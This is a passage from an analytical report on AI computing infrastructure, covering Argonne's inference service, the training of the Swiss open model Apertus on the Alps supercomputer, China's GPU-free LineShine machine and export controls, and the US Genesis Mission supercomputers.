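4. The node keeps the model loaded until it has had no requests for two hours.

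If requests pile up, the software starts more copies of the model on other nodes. Tanikanti and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on one node with the model already loaded, sending requests both through the gateway and directly.

| | Through the gateway | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay at one request a second | 9.2 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Median delay, 1,000 requests at once | 46.9 seconds | 80.2 seconds |
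| Tokens per second, 1,000 requests at once | 1,677 | 1,054 |

The gateway adds about six seconds of delay under light load. Under heavy load it does better than direct access, because it queues requests more efficiently than the model server's own front end. In another test, four copies of the model produced 2.9 times as many tokens as one and cut the median delay from 54.5 to 16.0 seconds.

Commercial services respond faster. With a smaller model, Argonne's median delay was 16.3 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Argonne produced more tokens per second in that test, but OpenAI limits how many requests a customer may send, so the result is a poor measure of OpenAI's capacity.

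Over ten months, 76 users sent 8.7 million requests and received more than 10 billion tokens. The average was about 380 tokens a second, less than a quarter of what one of the 24 nodes can deliver. More than half of the tokens came from 49 large batch requests, which run as ordinary queued jobs and do not need a hot node.

Keeping nodes hot between requests uses a lot of energy for so few users. If an idle node draws one kilowatt (an illustrative value), it uses as much energy in two hours as about 8,000 median Gemini prompts. Google also keeps machines in reserve, but it can spread their energy use over far more requests.

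### What a failure costs

At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, an eight-GPU server would fail about once in nine months. In a group of 2,048 such servers, one would fail every three hours, whether the group was training one model or serving thousands of users. If recovery takes ten minutes, an ordinary training job loses that time on all 16,384 GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours, while an inference service loses it only on the failed server's eight GPUs, or 1.3 GPU-hours.

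The failed server also drops the requests it was processing, which can be several hundred at full load. Another server can take them over, but it has to process the prompts again because the KV cache is lost. At Argonne, scripts monitor the model servers and restart any that fail.

A training job can wait ten minutes for a replacement node, but a chatbot user notices a delay of seconds, so operators of inference services need spare machines with the model already loaded. They can spread a service across many regions because separate copies of the model don't exchange gradients, which makes it easier to find power than for a single training campus.

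### How computing divides between training and inference

Recent figures for inference's share of AI energy are scarce. Yang and Armour cite a 2022 paper in which Google attributed about three fifths of its machine-learning energy to inference, but that paper predates ChatGPT and reasoning models. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* attributes the "vast majority" of AI energy to inference without giving a number. For companies with many users, 70–90% seems a reasonable guess for late 2026, and 60% is probably too low.

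A rough calculation supports this. The hypothetical training run of 10^26 operations in the first section took 104 gigawatt-hours. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, according to Oviedo and colleagues. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those queries would use as much energy as the training run in about four months. Roughly 700 million agent tasks at 150 watt-hours each would also use that much. But developers run many experiments and failed attempts for every model they release, which raises training's share of the total energy.

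The split between training and inference also depends on the unit of measurement. Inference has a smaller share of operations than of energy because decoding performs few operations for the energy it uses. Some inference takes place during training, as in Beam's reinforcement learning stage.

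## Alps and Apertus: training an open language model on a Swiss public machine

Argonne had to fit a chatbot service onto a machine built for queued jobs. Researchers in Switzerland faced a harder version of this problem when they trained a language model from scratch on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs Alps, developed the model, Apertus, with the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. The team released the model's weights, code, intermediate checkpoints and the scripts that rebuild the training data, whereas companies that call their models open usually release only the finished weights.

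### The machine and the run

Alps has 10,752 GH200 superchips, the type JUPITER uses, in nodes of four. It reaches 0.434 exaflop/s on the HPL benchmark. The same network also connects older GPUs and ordinary processors. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how CSCS divides the machine into "vClusters", groups of nodes that each behave like a separate supercomputer with its own software. Engineers can move a node to another group by relabelling and reconfiguring it. The Apertus training ran in a group of about 1,500 nodes.

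The technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), *Apertus*, describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the larger one it gives these figures:

| | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not English |
| GPUs | 2,048, later 4,096 |
| Operations | 6.74×10^24 |
| GPU time | about 6 million hours, without failures and downtime |
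| Speed on 4,096 GPUs | 723 tokens per second per GPU |
| Energy used by the chips | about 5 gigawatt-hours |

The run used about 75 times as many operations as the longest finished AuroraGPT run and a little under a fifth as many as training Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

To measure scaling efficiency, the team kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens and raised the number of GPUs from 32 to 4,096. Efficiency at 4,096 GPUs was 80%, so 128 times as many GPUs trained the model about 102 times as fast. Each GPU did about 325 teraflop/s of useful work, or 33% of its 16-bit peak, compared with 21% for Beam and 40% for Meta's Llama 3.

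At full speed on 4,096 GPUs, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic once everything is set up, which leaves about a third of the time for failures, restarts and slow running. Pretraining of the two models lasted from March to early August 2025, after preparations that began in 2024.

The team doubled both the number of nodes and the batch size for the 70B model after 4.4 trillion tokens. Large batches do less harm late in training, so this was a sensible way around the batch-size limit that keeps AuroraGPT's jobs small.

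### Making room on a shared machine

AI researchers change their software constantly, so CSCS lets them bring their own in containers, packages that hold a program and its libraries. Most researchers build theirs from NVIDIA's standard images. When a container starts, Alps adds the drivers and network libraries that the program needs to use the hardware at full speed.

Long runs also need reserved time, so CSCS set up a separate queue for large jobs, with spare nodes and a 48-hour limit. Each job submitted its successor, and a scheduler rule let only one run at a time. A few minutes before the limit, the scheduler signalled the job to save a checkpoint and stop. Otherwise the job saved every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. The team says it chose this interval with the Young–Daly formula, but the formula gives about six minutes if each save takes five seconds and failures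 are four hours apart, which fits the team's rough description. The team may have allowed for slower training while the machine wrote each checkpoint in the background.

The vClusters helped CSCS manage competing priorities. It could install updates for other users and postpone them on the Apertus nodes. It added nodes when the release date approached and guaranteed a minimum number when other work, such as entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, took up most of Alps. CSCS could not plan for the storm that interrupted the cooling system, which uses water from Lake Lugano.

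The centre's progress on node checks is less clear. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe short tests of temperature, memory and network that run just before a job starts and stop it if a node looks faulty. Seven months later, Coles and colleagues wrote that CSCS was still developing such a tool as a shared service, and that projects had been writing their own. The Apertus team probably had an early version of the shared tool.

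The technical report lists a core team of 17, who worked on the faults with CSCS engineers, NVIDIA and the manufacturer HPE. Screens around the CSCS offices showed the run's progress against its deadlines. When the run suddenly slowed, engineers often had to collect data from several systems before they could guess at a cause, and Coles and colleagues admit this became very stressful as deadlines approached. CSCS is now building ready-made collections of this data.

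Preparing the text also caused trouble for people outside the project. Researchers used a 400-gigabit-per-second connection to check huge numbers of websites for rules on AI use, which looked like an attack to internet providers. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to services they needed. Converting the text to tokens took only about 60 node-hours in the best set-up, but it made the shared storage less available to other users.

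### What broke, and why

The table lists the main faults in pretraining.

| How it showed | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Speed varied between identical runs | Other users' jobs slowed the shared disks that held the training text | Move the text to flash storage |
| Large jobs started slowly | Every node read the same 20-gigabyte container file | Spread the file over many storage servers |
| Occasional crashes | Thousands of processes used one shared folder for compiled GPU code | Keep the compiled code in each node's memory |
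| Collective operations slowed on many nodes | Control messages waited behind bulk data in the network | Send them in the correct priority class |
| Unstable communication, slow restarts | Two network libraries had mismatched versions | Use only a tested combination |
| Poor scaling | Many small exchanges of gradients, each with a fixed delay | Merge them into fewer, larger ones |
| Nodes crashed during long jobs | A timing bug in the Linux kernel, which GPU driver calls could trigger | Patch the driver to avoid the bug |
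| GPUs ran out of memory | Linux kept copies of files in GPU memory and failed to remove them | Clear them before each job; later, a new driver |
| Erratic speed and kernel warnings | A driver feature for moving data into GPU memory flooded some CPU cores with interrupts | Switch the feature off until a fixed driver arrived |
| Lower speed with Linux's default settings | The use of very large memory pages | Let users switch them off |
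| Jobs crashed at the start | A bug in NVIDIA's runtime compiler | Build a container with a newer compiler |
| The model's code did not compile | A new activation function clashed with PyTorch's compiler | Write a custom GPU routine, later made about 20% faster |
| Gradients grew late in training | A delayed calculation in the training software Megatron | Remove the delay |

Two of the memory faults come from the design of the GH200, which lets the CPU and GPU use each other's memory. Linux did not treat GPU memory as reserved for the training job. Until the new driver arrived, CSCS accepted a node only if a job could claim at least 90% of the node's GPU memory, but files could still build up in that memory during a long run.

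Developers had fixed the kernel bug in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it. Shared centres are slow to change kernels because an update can break other users' programs.

Storage problems that seemed solved came back when training of the 8B model began, because it reads text faster than the 70B model.

Many of these faults hardly appear in small tests. If each node has a probability p of causing a failure at the start, independently of the others, then for n nodes:

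chance that the job fails = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Coles and colleagues found a case of this in reinforcement learning software, where programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port. With p = 0.6% and 256 nodes, the formula gives 79%, in line with the roughly 78% they report. Every GPU also loaded its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model from disk, which overwhelmed the storage. Now one process loads the model and sends it to the rest over the network. Other parts of the software timed out too early because their built-in limits were suited to small clusters. Building one container for this work took 8 to 10 hours, so even a small correction could take a day.

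The team also sped up training by shifting power from memory to the GPU's cores. CSCS let users do this because each superchip has a fixed power budget and training is usually limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

### How good is Apertus?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured the scores below in 2025, using the versions of the models tuned to follow instructions. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open. Meta and Alibaba released only the weights of Llama and Qwen.

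| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
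| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, calls the model "competitive with top open models at an equivalent scale". That is fair in comparison with other fully open models, especially outside English, but not with Llama and Qwen, which recall more facts, even about Switzerland.

The gap to the best open models of late 2026 is almost certainly wider. Beam has seven times as many parameters as Apertus, and its reinforcement learning alone used newer GPUs, and more than twice as many as Apertus ever had. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the* (Ibrahim, 2026) finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit how competitive Apertus is.

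### Where the shortfall comes from

Compute explains little of the performance gap between Apertus and models released around the same time. Meta trained the 70B Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus, so the two runs needed a similar number of operations. OLMo 2 32B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens with roughly a sixth of the operations, and it still beats Apertus in English knowledge and mathematics. Compute explains more of the gap between Apertus and the models of late 2026.

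The data rules probably explain some of the model's shortfall in performance, but not most of it. The team removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including text from earlier years. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. To keep the model from memorising text, the team also left 2% of tokens out of the training objective. These amounts are small, although the sites that opt out may have better text than average. The large share of other languages must also have reduced English performance somewhat, but the team chose that mix to suit the model's purpose.

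The 8B model was trained under the same rules, but before instruction tuning it was only 1.8 points behind the similar-sized Llama on MMLU, while the 70B model was 10.7 points behind its counterpart. The gap to Qwen2.5 also grew, from 10 points for the 8B model to 18 for the 70B. Missing text might hurt a larger model more, but a problem in the 70B training run seems more likely.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the 70B model's learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, was too low from the start. It peaked at about a tenth of the 8B model's. Models usually improve noticeably when developers lower the rate near the end of training, but the 70B model barely did. The team says the tight schedule left no time to test other values at this scale. More staff and time for such tests might have helped more than extra GPUs. The team also tried switching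 to FP8 late in the run. This raised speed by 26%, but after about 300 billion tokens the prediction error jumped, and they went back to BF16.

Much of Apertus's weakness in mathematics and programming comes from the later stages of training. Most of the competing models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, and the first Apertus had not. SmolLM3, a fully open model with only 3 billion parameters, scored 51.8 on MATH against 30.8 for Apertus 70B, a gap that a shortage of compute cannot explain.

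### Should the public pay for its own model?

Supporters argue that users and researchers can see what went into the model. Control of the data also allows better experiments. The team put passages from out-of-copyright books into the training text up to 128 times, and the model learned to recite only 22 of the 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Slightly different copies of these works are common on the web, which defeats the method for preventing memorisation.

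The second argument is that the team designed its data rules to meet the EU AI Act, and a company or public office that builds on Apertus can check those rules. The canton of Ticino uses a tuned version to translate confidential documents on its own computers, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

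Small languages benefit as well. Apertus scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating the standard form of Romansh, a Swiss national language, into German. Llama 3.3 scored 35.6. The project also gave CSCS engineers experience in keeping a 4,096-GPU run going for months, and fixes such as the one for network priorities help other centres with the same equipment.

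An obvious objection is that the money would do more if spent on adapting existing open models. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, 90 days on 4,096 GPUs cost about $18 million, less than the equipment at Colossus 2 costs xAI in a day. Training an existing model on another 500 billion tokens of Swiss and other neglected text would cost a thirtieth as much, and that model would already score higher. Skilled people are probably the scarce resource, and they could have spent those months on mathematics, programming and tool use.

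The objection seems right for users who only want good answers. It is weaker for anyone who needs to know what a model was trained on, because later tuning cannot reveal or remove the data that Meta or Alibaba used. Adapting OLMo 2 would have kept the data open, but its developers focused on English. A centre that only adapts models does not learn to train one from scratch, which matters if companies stop releasing weights.

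Apertus still leaves Switzerland dependent on foreign technology. It runs on American chips, uses a modified tokeniser from the French company Mistral, and was trained to handle controversial topics using answers scored by Alibaba's Qwen3. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), CSCS director Thomas Schulthess says that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

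### Apertus 1.5

On 24 July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which extends the first model. It accepts images and sound, and CSCS reports better reasoning, instruction following and tool use, which were among the first version's weak points. The announcement contains no benchmark scores, so it does not show how much of the gap has closed. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models. The team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for limited hardware.

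The Swiss company Proton has offered Apertus 1.5 in its assistant Lumo since September. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Commercial developers have long had such feedback for their later training stages.

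## LineShine: China's exascale machine without GPUs

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, has no GPUs, and its designers describe its processors, network and storage as entirely Chinese. In June 2026 it became the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 since 2017. It stayed first in November, on a list with only 27 new machines, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

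Lu Yutong, the centre's director, led the design. Work on the hardware began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, is the main outside source on the machine.

LineShine has 45,360 LX2 processors, two in each of its 22,680 nodes. El Capitan has about as many GPUs and a slightly higher theoretical peak, but LineShine beats it on HPL because it reaches 80% of its peak, compared with 64% for El Capitan. In *ISC'26 recap*, Lockwood points out that a machine without GPUs loses no time copying data between CPU and GPU. That may explain LineShine's advantage over Frontier and Aurora, but El Capitan's CPUs and GPUs share memory, so its lower efficiency must have another cause.

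The HPL run drew 42.2 megawatts and achieved 52.07 gigaflops per watt, equivalent to 19.2 megawatts per exaflop/s. El Capitan does better at 16.4, but LineShine meets the old US goal of 20 and needs half as much power per exaflop/s as Aurora. Based on the matrix size in Dongarra's report, the run must have taken about four and a half hours. If interruptions from all causes were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 run, only about one in 55 jobs using all the processors would run that long without interruption. LineShine is therefore probably more reliable than that, unless the team needed many attempts.

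The Chinese-made network, LingQi, gives each node 1.6 terabits a second of bandwidth. It has four levels of switches, and only one level uses optical links, which are expensive. Lockwood infers from a diagram that distant parts of the machine share about an eighth of the bandwidth their nodes could use. This is enough for HPL, because most of its traffic can stay local.

### How matrix instructions differ from a GPU

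The LX2 has 304 cores that use the instruction set of the British company Arm. Each core runs ordinary programs, but it also has two kinds of instruction for bulk arithmetic. A vector instruction multiplies eight pairs of 64-bit numbers at once. A matrix instruction works as follows:

1. The core reads eight numbers from a column of one matrix and eight from a row of the other.
2. It multiplies each of the first eight by each of the second eight, which gives 64 products.
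3. It adds these to 64 running totals that stay inside the core.
4. It repeats this with the next column and row until the totals form a block of the finished product.

Reading 16 numbers thus feeds 128 operations (64 multiplications and 64 additions). One such instruction per cycle gives the processor's rated speed:

304 cores × 1.55 billion cycles a second × 128 operations = 60.3 teraflop/s

*Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on simulating charged particles, puts this at about four times the speed of the vector instructions.

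On a GPU, groups of threads fill a matrix unit together, and the chip switches between thousands of threads so that it keeps working while some wait for memory. A CPU program usually has to prepare the work and send it to the GPU. On the LX2, a single thread can branch, handle irregular data and issue matrix instructions itself. Lockwood expects this design to suit the small or oddly shaped matrices common in simulation, but to use more energy per operation than a GPU's matrix unit.

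Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big, regular matrices, which GPUs do well. *SMEPilot* (2026), a general study of language models on Arm matrix instructions, finds that these instructions help little with generating text token by token or with steps such as normalisation. For those steps, they can even be slower than a core's other instructions.

### Who made the chips, and who paid?

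The designers have not said who developed the LX2, where it was made or by what process. *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* (Harold, 2026) names Huawei as the chip's vendor but offers no evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* also considers a joint design by Huawei and the Shenzhen centre, or a separate state-backed developer. The machine appears to use Huawei's mathematics and communication libraries, so Huawei probably had some role, but a customer can use those libraries on another company's chip.

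Which factory made the chips matters more for judging export controls. LineShine needed about 91,000 compute dies, two per processor. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, reports that each die has 160 cores, of which eight are switched off. Chip makers commonly switch off cores to sell dies with a few defects, so this does not identify the factory. Lockwood thinks foreign factories may have made or assembled some parts.

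The origin of LineShine's fast memory is unclear. *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (People's Daily, 2026) describes it as homegrown. Its size and speed match HBM2e, an older standard that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT may have begun shipping in 2025, but Cozma suspects it is a separate Chinese design.

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes tests on a 256-node pilot system with LX2 chips, so working processors existed by August 2025.

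The funding is just as unclear. *ISC'26 recap* quotes a New York Times report that people in China told Dongarra the machine had no government money, so its designers felt free to submit results. This is hard to believe of a machine in a national centre. The LX2 also has LineShine's own network adapter built in, so its developer is unlikely to have expected to recover the cost by selling the LX2 elsewhere. The money may have come from a company owned by a public body, but this is a guess.

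### What the machine can do for AI

The LX2 draws about as much power as NVIDIA's H100, so the two make a fair comparison. The LX2 figures come from Dongarra and from *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), and the H100 figures come from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Per chip | LX2 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 (teraflop/s) | 60 | 67 |
| BF16 (teraflop/s) | 240 | 989 |
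| FP8 (teraflop/s) | none listed | 1,979 |
| 8-bit integers (trillion operations a second) | 960 | 1,979 |
| Fast memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 |
| Bandwidth of fast memory (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Rated power (watts) | 690 | 700 |

The two chips are close in simulation arithmetic, but in BF16 the H100 is four times as fast. For the whole machine:

- Processors: 13,789,440 cores ÷ 304 = 45,360
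- BF16 peak: 45,360 × 240 teraflop/s = 10.9 exaflop/s
- Equivalent in H100s: 10.9 exaflop/s ÷ 989 teraflop/s = about 11,000

That is about two thirds as many as Meta used for Llama 3, and LineShine's peak is about a twentieth of what Colossus had in March 2025. LineShine is not exceptional even among public machines. Alps has almost the same 16-bit peak with a fifth of the HPL speed, and JUPITER has twice the peak and draws well under half the power on HPL.

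LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, 73% of its BF16 peak, so the software uses the hardware well. The LX2 is only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, which limits how much any program can gain from mixed precision. LineShine's HPL-MxP score was 3.6 times its HPL score, while El Capitan's was 9.2 times its own HPL score.

Zhang and colleagues and Dongarra both list 8-bit integers among the formats the machine supports, although Lockwood writes that it has no 8-bit support. It seems to lack 8-bit floating point (FP8). Integers are evenly spaced, so a scale coarse enough for the largest gradients rounds the smallest to zero. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent and covers a much wider range, which makes it easier to train with. Developers use 8-bit integers mainly to run finished models. The practical loss may be modest, because FP8 sped up Apertus's training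 by only 26% before the team had to abandon the format.

The machine looks better for inference, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed. Its fast memory has about as much total bandwidth as 54,000 H100s. But each processor has only 32 gigabytes of it, enough for 16 billion 16-bit parameters, so larger models have to use slower memory or be split among processors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, each block of fast memory delivered 450 gigabytes a second to its own group of 38 cores, but only 45 to the node's other processor.

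### Published AI work and the token rate

Zhang and colleagues used 40,960 of the processors to train a 6.3-billion-parameter model that reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed data. The run sustained 1.54 exaflop/s in BF16, or 15.7% utilisation. They also report 2.16 exaflop/s, a figure that excludes communication and reading and writing data.

A training step on one node originally took 51 seconds. Better use of the fast memory halved that, and rewritten matrix routines cut it to under 8 seconds. PyTorch's overhead had taken up 24% of the running time, because developers have tuned such software mainly for GPUs. Further changes reduced the step to 5 seconds.

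The speed measurements covered 20 training steps, with the first ten discarded as warm-up. At full scale that is probably about two minutes, too short to show whether the machine could sustain a run of several weeks. The paper also reports that the full machine reached a lower prediction error in 50 steps than four nodes did in 5,000. But at the same workload per node, the full machine processed about 50 times as much data in those 50 steps as the four nodes did in 5,000, so the comparison is of little use for judging efficiency.

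At this rate, and without failures, LineShine would take about 51 days to perform the operations needed to train Apertus 70B, more than nine months for Llama 3, and just over two years for 10^26 operations. A language model might run faster or slower than this image model.

*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model with 11.5 billion parameters that predicts the forces between atoms. The model needs 32-bit arithmetic because small errors in the forces would spoil the simulations that use them. LineShine reached 1.2 exaflop/s, 24% of its peak at that precision. CNIS, another Chinese exascale machine, has about 45,000 GPU-type accelerators. It was slightly slower, at 1.0 exaflop/s, but reached 35.5% of its peak.

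Other projects use AI inside a larger simulation. For example, Dongarra describes an AI weather model that combined observations with 10,240 parallel forecasts and produced a 30-day forecast, all in two hours. *CerebroSim* (2026) is a biological simulation of a brain with 100 trillion connections, not a giant AI model.

Chinese media reported a rate of 578 tokens a second, which measures how fast a trained model generates text. One LineShine node has enough memory bandwidth, in theory, to read a model of 7 billion 16-bit parameters about 570 times a second, and so to generate about 570 tokens a second. A small part of the machine could therefore reach the reported rate, and the rate is almost no guide to training speed. Zhang and colleagues' training run processed roughly 40 million tokens a second, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, but those tokens were pieces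 of satellite images.

### Did US export controls fail?

American firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added the centres behind China's Tianhe supercomputers in 2015 and the Shenzhen centre in 2021. In 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China and extended the rules to chips that foreign factories make with US technology for Chinese supercomputers.

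At the June 2026 conference where LineShine debuted, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood concludes that the US in effect used the ranking as a list of targets, and that the bans did not stop China from building the world's fastest machine for simulation. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* likewise says the controls did not stop China's supercomputing ambitions.

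This seems right for simulation. LineShine also leads HPCG, the test dominated by memory access, so its strong performance isn't limited to one benchmark. It is less clear whether the controls caused China to develop its own chips, because the country had been building its own supercomputers for decades, and Sunway TaihuLight already led the TOP500 list with Chinese processors in 2016. If a foreign factory made the LX2 despite the rules, the problem would be enforcement rather than Chinese self-sufficiency.

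Harold concludes instead that, although China built a supercomputer despite the controls, they have so far stopped it from building an AI supercomputer. LineShine's BF16 peak and its fourth place on HPL-MxP partly support this, since the machine is weak at AI for its size. But Harold assumes that the designers used CPUs because they could not get accelerators, and CNIS shows that China can build an exascale machine with accelerators. One centre's choice of processor is also poor evidence of what the country's AI companies can buy or make.

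Those companies do China's frontier training, in data centres they own or rent. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with the export rules of the time. Developers also use Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend. Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, quotes an official figure of 2,592 exaflops for the country's AI computing capacity in September 2026, up 146% in a year. If that counts 16-bit operations, LineShine's peak is about 0.4% of it, so any judgement on whether the controls slow Chinese AI has to be based on the rest of that capacity.

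### A machine for simulation

Lockwood sees LineShine mainly as a sign that simulation and AI are diverging, because someone in China chose to spend hundreds of millions on a machine for physics. The chips support this view, since NVIDIA's B300 delivers 1.2 teraflop/s in native FP64, a fiftieth of what the LX2 delivers. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026) argues that generative AI is reshaping the hardware that scientific computing depends on. A country that wants fast 64-bit arithmetic has fewer chips to choose from, although AMD still sells chips that provide it.

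LineShine's designers describe it as bringing high-performance computing and AI together. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* says the CPUs have matrix units so that they can handle AI tasks efficiently without GPUs. Several of the 14 LineShine projects entered for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes used AI. The machine is fast enough for scientific models with a few billion parameters, and a simulation can run on the same chips as the model. A company training a frontier language model would get the same peak 16-bit performance from 11,000 H100s, which would need about 17 megawatts at Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, compared with LineShine's 42.

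## The Genesis Mission machines: how the US government buys AI clusters with vendors

China built LineShine mainly for simulation, whereas the US government now wants its new supercomputers largely for AI. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). That would require growth of about 7% a year. The DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the platform meant to achieve this, which connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets.

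It is unclear how to measure the Genesis Mission's success. According to the American Institute of Physics, when a congressman asked, Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country gets $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion. Drug discovery is only one field, and the second measure would require putting a dollar value on each discovery.

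### Six machines, one of them in service

DOE laboratories plan six machines that officials or suppliers have linked to the Genesis Mission or announced alongside it. DOE and its partners gave no power figures when they announced them.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Promised for | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,060 AMD MI355X | early 2026 | in service |
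| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | 2028, users in 2029 | on order |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | first half of 2026 | announced; Lux opened first |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | no date | announced |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | 2027–2028 | on order |
| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | 2027–2028 | on order |

Lux entered the TOP500 in November 2026 in 14th place, with 220.79 petaflop/s on HPL. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. OLCF, which runs it, lists a peak of 20 exaflop/s in FP8. The 16-bit peak should be half that, about the same as LineShine's and a twentieth of what Colossus had in March 2025. At the 33% utilisation the Apertus team achieved, Lux could retrain Apertus 70B from scratch in just over three weeks. A training run of 10^26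 operations would take the whole machine more than nine months, even at 40% utilisation and without failures.

AMD rates the MI355X at 1,400 watts, so Lux's accelerators can draw about 5.7 megawatts. Processors, network and cooling probably bring the total to between 8 and 12 megawatts.

Solstice would be far larger, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. NVIDIA announced it and Equinox in October 2025, with Oracle as a partner. At 40% utilisation, Solstice could do 10^26 operations in under two weeks. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would need 150 megawatts, about four times what Aurora draws, and newer chips probably need more. Colossus 2 cost a little over $80,000 per chip, including buildings, which implies about $8 billion for Solstice. There is little sign yet that a machine of this size is close. In July 2026, after Equinox's promised date had passed, AMD still expected Lux to be the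 first Genesis platform in operation. AMD competes with NVIDIA, but Amir's report in November is consistent with that forecast.

The two Los Alamos machines belong to DOE's nuclear weapons branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and HPE will build both. NNSA (2026) expected a first server with NVIDIA's new Vera processor that summer, for testing.

### Ordering a machine years ahead

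DOE bought its exascale machines in roughly this way, and is buying Discovery similarly:

1. A laboratory works out what its scientists will need in four or five years, and invites bids for a machine that reaches a given speed on its own programs.
2. DOE pays for some of the development. For the exascale machines, its PathForward programme gave six companies $258 million from 2017, and the companies had to cover at least 40% of the cost themselves.
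3. The winner builds the machine, often with chips that did not exist when it made its bid.
4. The laboratory tests the machine before accepting it. The government controls it from then on and decides who gets the time.

Oak Ridge invited bids for Discovery in 2024, and DOE announced the winners, HPE and AMD, in October 2025. According to Electronics360, the machine should come online in 2028 and open to users in 2029, about five years after the call for bids. Selected research teams can use some of that time to adapt their programs.

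This method's weakness is that the laboratory has to guess what it will need. An order placed in 2021 would have reflected AI as it was before ChatGPT. The supplier can also fail to deliver, as Intel did with the first plan for Aurora.

### Sharing a machine with its maker

The Department of Energy (DOE) tried what it calls a new public-private partnership model for Lux. According to *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), joint investment will cut the time to set up a machine "from years to months", and both sides will share the computing power.

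The terms are only partly public.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reports that the laboratory hosts the machines while the companies pay for hardware and software. OLCF describes AMD as "co-investing with DOE", which implies that DOE also pays for part of Lux. DOE put the total for Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion of public and private money but did not give the split, so it is impossible to tell how much of Lux is AMD's contribution and how much is an ordinary purchase.

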